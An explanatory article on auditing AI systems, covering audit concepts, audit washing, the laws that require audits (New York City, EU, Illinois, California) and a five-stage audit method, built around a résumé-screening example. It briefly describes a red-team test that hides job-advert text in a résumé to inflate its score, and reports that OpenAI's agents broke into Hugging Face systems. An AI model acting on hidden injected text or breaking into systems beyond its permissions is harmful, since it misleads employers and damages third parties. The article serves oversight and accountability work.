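# Auditing AI systems for accountability: internal and external auditors, risk documentation, trade-offs and redress

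## What is an AI audit, and what is it for?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion to someone who can act on it. Auditors have examined hiring software, social media platforms and DNA-analysis programs, and several laws now require such audits. AI auditing is much newer than financial auditing, and the word "audit" still covers very different things. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, notes that one law may use the word for a company's self-assessment and another for a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

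### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company sells software that screens résumés and gives every applicant a score. An employer with 1,000 applications interviews the 100 people who score highest. Those interviews go to 60 of the 500 men who applied and 40 of the 500 women.

Whether those figures show a fault depends on the audit criterion, meaning the rule, standard or claim against which the auditor judges the evidence. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives a list of AI principles as an example of a vague criterion and the four-fifths rule as an example of an exact one. The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. The auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treats a result below 0.8, known as the impact ratio, as a warning sign. Here, 8 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men get interviews,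 so the impact ratio is 0.67. If the criterion had been that the vendor "takes fairness seriously", the same figures could have supported almost any conclusion.

The auditee, the organisation under examination, could be the vendor or the employer, and the choice affects what the audit finds. Men's and women's scores can have the same average and still lead to unequal numbers of interviews, because one group's scores may spread more widely and fill more of the top 100. An auditor who compares average scores at the vendor's office will miss this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes from aircraft certification the rule that a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system, which would catch the problem. AI practice is far from following this rule. The paper cites a count in which more than 57 per cent of the measures for responsible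 AI applied to the model and only 3 per cent to the full system.

The auditor has to stand apart from the people who made the thing. ISO, the international standards body, has a general definition of an audit, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in *Audit*; under it, the people who carry out the audit must not be responsible for what they examine. Birhane and colleagues ask for the same separation from the engineering team, and they accept that an auditor may work for the same company. (How much that weakens the result is a question about internal and external auditors.)

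*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists test results, logs, data, documentation and records of development and deployment as evidence. What the auditor could see and test limits how much confidence the conclusion deserves, which auditors call the assurance level. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want every audit report to state this level, along with the scope, the reasoning and the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. A usable conclusion about the résumé software might be that, on last year's applications and with this cut-off, the impact ratio for women was 0.67 against a criterion of 0.8, and that the finding is no longer valid if the vendor retrains the model.

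The audience for an audit shapes the rest of its design. The vendor's engineers want to know which feature of a résumé produces the gap, while a regulator may care only whether the employer broke a rule. Birhane and colleagues list the auditee, regulators, the public and a company's own legal or product staff as possible audiences. Their definition also requires a link to some consequential judgement, so their survey did not count papers that study fairness in the abstract as audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) draws the boundary differently. It reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

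### Tests, assessments and certificates

Several other activities produce a report about an AI system, and vendors sometimes present them as audits.

A benchmark test runs a system on a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The résumé vendor might feed in 5,000 old applications and find that the software agrees with experienced recruiters 88 per cent of the time. This measures agreement, but it doesn't establish whether 88 per cent is enough or whether the recruiters were themselves fair. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing a system's properties, verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic assessment that can draw on both. A benchmark score can therefore be used as evidence in an audit. Benchmarks also usually describe a system before anyone relies on it, whereas the functional audits in *Towards Auditing AI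 Systems in the Wild* (2026) examine whether a system still works as intended after deployment.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. A red team might paste the job advertisement into a résumé in white text, invisible to a recruiter, and see whether the résumé's score rises. A higher score would show that the weakness exists, but not how many applicants exploit it. If the trick fails, others might still work. An auditor assessing the system against a criterion about manipulation would want the red team's records, including those of failed attempts.

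An organisation typically carries out an impact assessment itself, before launching a system, to work out whom the system could harm and how. An employer assessing a hiring system, for example, might write that applicants with career breaks could lose out. An auditor can later check these expectations against evidence of what happened, which is the main difference between an audit and an impact assessment.

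An audit can result in a certificate, a statement that the auditee has met a standard. A certificate is easy to misread without knowing what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify "AI management systems", the arrangements by which an organisation runs its AI work. IEC (2025), the co-publisher, classes such certification as a third-party conformity assessment. Because the certificate covers the organisation's management, our vendor could legitimately hold one while selling software with an impact ratio of 0.67.

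### Two traditions

AI auditors inherited their methods from two groups of people who had little to do with each other.

Financial auditors came first, and their main purpose, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), is to assure investors, lenders and regulators that an organisation's financial information is reliable. They do this by tracing entries in the accounts back to invoices and by testing controls, such as the rule that a second person must approve a large payment. IT auditors applied the same approach to computers, checking who may change the code and whether the log shows every change. In the résumé case, an auditor from this tradition would ask who approved the last model update, what bias tests the vendor ran beforehand, and whether complaints from applicants ever reached an engineer.

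Auditing in this way also changes the organisation being audited. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls an audit "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations start to keep the records that auditors will want. This helps because a vendor that never logged its scores cannot discover a figure like the earlier 0.67 for its own system. But staff can also learn to produce good records of a bad process, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that some financial audits became "ceremonial" in this way.

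Social scientists developed the other tradition to detect discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how two testers who are alike in every relevant respect except, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers record how the landlord treats each of them. One pair proves little, because a landlord's behaviour can vary for unrelated reasons, but a consistent difference across many pairs is hard to explain without discrimination. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar studies of algorithms, in which real or simulated users interact with a system and researchers compare the results. The method suits résumé-screening software well, because an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name from Emily to Daniel, and repeat this with a few hundred different résumés.

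An auditor can examine an AI system without an invitation if the system is open to the public. Journalists and academics with no formal tie to the makers of deployed systems have done so. *Auditing AI*, an encyclopedia entry, gives as an example the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported racial bias against defendants of colour.

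Each tradition has a limitation that the other partly makes up for. Paired résumés can show that a name changes the score, but because the pairs are otherwise identical, they can't reveal a disadvantage that comes from real differences between applicants. If the software marks down career breaks, and more women than men have them, Emily and Daniel will still score the same. The auditor would find that gap in the vendor's records of actual applicants, but those records include only what the vendor chose to keep.

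### Accountability in the EU's 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel set up by the European Commission, made one of the better-known attempts to say what AI audits are for. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines contain seven requirements, including privacy, fairness and transparency. The seventh, accountability, has four parts: auditability, minimising and reporting negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress.

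The European Commission endorsed all four the same day in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication to the European Parliament. It wrote that assessment by internal and external auditors, and the availability of their reports, "strongly contributes to the trustworthiness of the technology". It wanted external auditability especially for applications that affect fundamental rights. It said organisations should identify, assess, document and minimise potential negative impacts, with effort proportionate to the risk. Trade-offs between the requirements are "often unavoidable", it wrote, and organisations should handle them methodically and account for them. It also said people should have accessible ways to obtain adequate redress when an unjust adverse impact occurs.

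In the résumé software example, these four aims form a sequence. The vendor keeps scores and model versions so that an auditor can work out the impact ratio. The auditor's finding goes on record as a negative impact, and the vendor looks for a way to reduce it. Ignoring career breaks might narrow the gap but make the scores predict job performance less well, and monitoring the gap requires data on applicants' sex, which reduces their privacy. Somebody has to decide how to make these trade-offs and write down why. Redress is for applicants who have already lost an interview unfairly and those who may still lose one because the fix is incomplete. It also depends on the stored scores, since without them nobody could tell which applicants to reconsider.

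The Commission said the guidelines created no new legal obligations, and binding audit duties came only with later laws. A self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers followed in July 2020. Even if a team answers honestly, a checklist it fills in about its own product does not meet Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit.

### Someone who must answer

A well-conducted audit can still change nothing, and a definition of accountability from political science, which Kun applies to AI, explains why. An agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun illustrates this with Magna Carta, under which the barons were to elect 25 of their number in 1215. Any four of the 25 could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and if he refused, the 25 could use force.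 For the résumé software, the agent is the vendor or the employer. The forum might be a regulator, a court or a large customer, and the sanction might be a fine, an order to stop or a lost contract.

Kun considers the last element essential: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He notes a narrower view, which he attributes to Lindberg, that sanctions belong to accountability only when they punish failing to answer or answering badly. On that view, a vendor that discloses its 0.67 but does not change the software has met its obligation. Kun would disagree, because he thinks accountability is meant to improve future conduct, and his model therefore ends with changes to the AI system.

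Facebook's civil rights audit is a fair test of the two views. The company commissioned it in 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In their 89-page final report of July 2020, the auditors called Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied publicly that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody had the power to require more. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". The German Marshall Fund, which recounts the case, doubts that an audit with such a vague result can count as a success, and by Kun's definition it clearly fell short.

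### Audit washing

A weak audit can be worse than no audit. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance that a system complies with laws or norms, so that the auditee gets credit for work it has not done. This can happen when the auditee sets the criteria. US Federal Trade Commission settlements often require companies that have violated privacy to obtain outside assessments of their privacy programmes, but the assessors measure each company against its own goals. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services.

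Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits easily become this kind of thing and that external audits need credible standards. But a published standard doesn't guarantee a good audit either. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied ASB 018, a US standard for testing the software that forensic laboratories use to analyse complex DNA samples. Laboratories must test the software in their own setting before using it in criminal cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. A main purpose of the tests is to establish the limits of safe use, such as how many people's DNA a sample can contain before the results become unreliable.

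All five published audit reports that Jin and colleagues examined could pass as compliant, yet the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no limits on use in response to them. The researchers attribute this to the wording of the standard, which calls for laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, and laboratories can do that with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, and a report may leave out work that a laboratory did. Still, both limits and compliance can affect whether courts admit evidence. In two federal cases, judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratory's own study had established. A defendant cannot seek exclusion on that ground if the laboratory never set a limit. In another federal case, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

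Even a sound audit can mislead people who think it shows more than it does. Brundage and colleagues use a term from financial auditing, the "expectations gap", for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower task the auditor took on. An employer who reads that a résumé tool has "passed an independent bias audit" may assume that it treats disabled applicants fairly, even though the auditor may have checked only for bias by sex and race.

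## Which laws require AI audits?

Only two of the main AI audit requirements applied in December 2026: New York City's for hiring software and the European Union's for very large online platforms. Two more are already law but start later. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must show that they comply with the AI Act, and from January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor. California and New York State require frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, but don't require an audit.

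### Hiring tools in New York City

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

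The law requires the calculation of impact ratios but sets no minimum. If the résumé software in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though applicants might still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

The department's rules also limit which tools need an audit. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors needs no audit, and employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these criteria.

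The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000.

While the city was drafting its rules, BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that independent audits were not feasible because auditors had no agreed standards or professional body to oversee them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thought the city had gone too far in weakening the law to suit business. The section on bias audits covers what the published audits have found.

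### Large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The requirement began to apply to the first group in August 2023. The law firm Cooley notes that the act is not specific to AI, but platforms use AI to recommend posts, rank search results and remove content, so an auditor has to examine those systems to reach a conclusion.

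The platform hires and pays an outside auditor at least once a year. The audit is far broader than New York's. It checks the platform against all the act's due-diligence duties, from handling users' complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content, and against any codes of conduct the platform has signed. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is simply positive, the auditor must add recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it must justify its decision and describe what it will do instead.

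To be independent, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. An auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The platform must publish the audit report and its own response within three months of receiving the report. It may cut confidential material from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act. A negative audit opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission must first establish a breach.

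### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements before putting it on the market. The requirements for these systems include risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The kind of system determines who carries out the assessment.

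1. Some AI systems are safety components of products, such as lifts or toys, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment. The provider follows the procedure in that product law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it.
2. Other systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For every area except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system under Annex VI, and no notified body takes part.
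3. Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the act, it may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body. The same choice is open to a provider that has applied "common specifications", the Commission's substitute where standards are missing.
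4. If neither exists, or the provider has not fully applied them, a biometric system must go to a notified body under Annex VII.

The résumé vendor falls under the second point. In New York City, an employer may need an outside audit before using the vendor's software. In the EU, the vendor will do its own check of the software, but against many more requirements.

A self-assessment under Annex VI has three parts. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, complies with the act. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If all three checks pass, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and enters the system in an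 EU database. Annex VI doesn't require the people who check the system to be separate from the people who built it, so a provider can comply without doing anything that Birhane and colleagues would call an audit.

Under Annex VII, the notified body evaluates the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, demand further evidence and run its own tests. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and periodically audits the quality management system. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years and are renewable. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. A substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment, whichever assessment procedure was used.

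EU legislators explained this split in the act's preamble. Product-safety certifiers had little experience with the risks of AI outside physical products, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and made biometrics the exception. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other areas.

The public can normally see the declaration of conformity and any certificate in the database, but not the reasoning behind them. Entries for law enforcement and migration are in a restricted section. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

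None of this applied in December 2026. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards and that many countries were late in naming the authorities to enforce the act. The missing standards matter particularly for biometrics because, without standards or common specifications, every provider of a biometric system would have to use a notified body. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, with the two later dates as final deadlines, but the Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

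Digital-rights groups opposed the delay because it leaves people without the act's protections for longer. The delay also widens a gap in coverage, because a system already on the market before the rules apply to it generally needs no conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. The vendor therefore has 16 more months to sell résumé software that the rules may not cover for years.

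According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

### Frontier developers in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require outside audits of companies that develop AI models. Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois.

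The audit duty applies only to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a frontier model and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but they don't need an auditor.

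Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

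From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, the developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these duties. One of the duties is to follow its own framework, so the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. It must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, but the legislature did not specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards should be. The assessments of Google's privacy programme that the German Marshall Fund criticised had the same weakness. Illinois does go beyond self-set goals by also requiring the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

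Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve and, unlike the Digital Services Act, sets no waiting period for consultants. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit in unredacted form, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

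Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. The legislature seems to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain it, since it exempted unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests. Still, the state is in a weaker position than the European Commission, because the developer initially decides what the regulator will see.

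The Illinois General Assembly capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with up to 6 per cent of turnover under the Digital Services Act.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, under section 99 of the statute. DLA Piper's summary gives that date, but Cooley's gives 1 January 2028. A local news report, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, says that legislators extended the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which may be where the confusion started. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, naming its owners and contacts, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier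 model in Illinois. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The statute has no deadline for completing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

Cooley sees a good case for the audits. Other laws require companies to document how they manage risk, but an outside audit can show whether those procedures work and may find weaknesses before they lead to a lawsuit. The firm also says a developer might resist because an audit report can guide regulators' investigations and its findings can become evidence in court. According to the same news report, amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI developer Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the emergency management agency. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, and added protection for proprietary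 information.

### Disclosure without an audit

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the third state law built on the same template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require large frontier developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, and leave enforcement to the attorney general. Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether a developer follows its framework.

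California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described accountability under the law as protecting whistleblowers and penalising companies that don't comply. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed amendments to the bill that would also have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement was to start in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature dropped it before passing the bill.

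New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper, it allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as Illinois's law does, but lacks the whistleblower protections in the other two laws. New York legislators have proposed separate bills on outside verification, but as of July 2026, DLA Piper counted Illinois as the only state to require third-party audits of AI models.

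### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that address the supply of auditors but do not require developers to undergo an audit.

California's SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems and models. According to the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, the scheme is voluntary, starts on 1 January 2027 and comes under the state's Government Operations Agency. In July 2026, before the final amendments, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organisations as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a final vote of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and no votes against in the Senate. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, sponsored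 the bill, which AI safety groups supported and technology trade associations opposed.

California's AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyzes an earlier version, which set up a system for enrolling AI auditors with the state and minimum standards for any audit that a California statute requires. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the signed law creates a registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

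The bills regulate audits that nobody has to commission. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that they are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits", and that companies already paying for voluntary audits will have a clearer idea of their options. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer Congress to require technical assessments nationally. California is regulating audits before requiring them, which avoids part of the trouble the EU had when it set a compliance date before its standards were ready. But the developers with the most to hide are unlikely to volunteer for audits.

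Virginia's SB 384, also enacted in 2026, only directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effects it would have.

### Federal and Californian proposals

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper explains that large frontier developers would have to hire verification organisations for audits, and the federal government would license and oversee those organisations. For three years after enactment, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December 2026 that nobody had formally introduced the draft. Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers shouldn't face different rules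 in each state. But such a rule could displace Illinois's audits before many of them had taken place. If a federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would strengthen SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strictest duties would fall on companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to these companies, whereas in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act the auditee chooses its own auditor. Developers would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing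 them. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which according to Newsweek could suspend a model's training, use or release.

Bauer-Kahan's main argument is that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control therefore comes from companies that chose to report them.

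Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1, subject to technical fixes, and notes that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. He expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He answers that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier labs, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His reply is fair about who bears the direct costs, but those costs might still deter a smaller company from later growing past the threshold.

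A companion bill by State Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would make developers report every month how they divide their computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risk. An independent party would have to verify the figures. Both bills still need approval from the legislature and the governor.

### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Auditee | Auditor | Criterion | How often | Published | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
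|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies using covered hiring or promotion tools | Independent auditor | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity; no pass mark | Within the year before use | Summary of results | $500, then $1,500 per violation | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly EU users | External auditor hired by the platform | The act's due-diligence duties and codes of conduct | Yearly | Report without confidential parts | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
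| EU AI Act, Annex VI | Providers of most Annex III systems | The provider itself | The act's requirements for high-risk systems | Before sale and after substantial modification | Declaration in EU database, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Providers of biometric systems that cannot or do not choose to assess themselves | Notified body or public authority | Same as Annex VI | Same, plus periodic audits | Declaration and certificate in EU database, with exceptions | Same as Annex VI | From 2 December 2027 |
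| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Providers of products and safety components | Assessor under the product law | Same, plus the product law | As the product law requires | As the product law requires | Same as Annex VI | From 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | External auditor hired by the developer | The act's duties and the developer's own framework | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 |
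| California SB 53 | No audit | None | None | None | Framework and model reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | None | None | None | Framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Independent verification organisation | Depends on the assessment | Voluntary | Depends on the scheme's rules | None for declining an audit | From 1 January 2027 |
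| California AB 1405 | No new audit duty | Enrolled auditors | Standards for the auditors | Not applicable | Register of auditors | None for declining an audit | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | No audit | None | None | None | None | None | Enacted; feasibility study only |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Federally licensed verification organisation | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Discussion draft |
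| California AB 1 | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Evaluators assigned by the state | The strengthened SB 53 | Continuing | Not settled | Not settled | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | Frontier developers | Independent verifier | Accuracy of reports on computing use | Monthly reports | Monthly reports | Not settled | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

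## How does an audit identify, rate and document risks?

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, divided an AI audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting artefacts, testing and reflection. They designed the audit for a company's own auditors to carry out before a product launches, but an outside auditor can follow the same stages if the company hands over its documents. They illustrated the process with two imaginary products, a program that screens families for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

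### The five stages

During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and which criteria it has to meet. They read the product plan and look at similar systems already in use, but do little work on the system itself. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out whom the system could harm and how badly. A faulty abuse screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger, so it needs a much deeper audit than a photo booth, whose faults would mostly annoy or exclude customers. For the résumé software, the auditors would have to decide at this stage whether to examine only the scores or also the employer's practice of interviewing the top 100.

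During mapping, the auditors diagram how the system's parts connect, list the people responsible for each part and interview engineers, partly to learn what the team's usual metrics leave out. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety engineering method in which a team works out how a design could fail and what would follow. Aircraft and medical-device makers already used it, but Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied it to ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

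The auditors then use a checklist to collect the artefacts, which are the documents that the developers should have produced. If one is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it retrospectively. They also use the documents to decide what to test. In the photo-booth example, about 78 per cent of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test the booth on older faces.

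Auditors test the system according to the priorities set in the failure analysis. They choose inputs they expect to cause problems, record what happens and rate each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. Raji and colleagues estimate likelihood from these adversarial tests, which are a weak basis because testers deliberately look for failures, unlike ordinary users. Records of real use give a better estimate where they exist.

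In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the criteria they set at the start and agree a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks. They write a summary report and put all the documents in a "design history file", modelled on the one that US medical-device makers must keep. The company might launch the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and making the smile trigger optional, but it might cancel the abuse screen. Safety engineers usually set a tolerable level of risk. Raji and colleagues suggest that ethics needs something similar, but they don't propose a figure for how close to equal a system's performance across groups should be.

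Later frameworks cover more of a system's life and more of the people it affects. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* runs from deciding whether a system is worth building to monitoring it after launch, and it includes affected communities among the people to consider. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* treats auditing as a statistical problem in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a deployed system has broken a set limit, such as one on fairness or safety. For example, a résumé screener that passes in March could fail in September because different people are applying.

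Auditors also have to keep the work manageable. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, a comprehensive assessment usually covers roughly ten to thirty subcategories of risk, each narrow enough to assess with a single method. The catalogue also labels each subcategory by stage of development, so an auditor working before launch can set aside risks that only live data would reveal.

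### Where auditors look for risks

An auditor begins with the intended use, which the résumé vendor might describe as "ranking applicants for office jobs", and then asks how else customers are likely to use the product. An employer might use the scores to choose which existing staff to make redundant. A recruiter might treat a score of 61 as meaningfully better than 60. Raji and colleagues explain that designers' idealised picture of their system can differ greatly from how people use it, and expect designers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse.

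Many of the people the software could harm most never use it. For the résumé screener, they include applicants with career breaks, foreign degrees or disabilities. Developers can't always see their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review. Auditors can also identify risks from complaints about earlier versions and failures of similar products.

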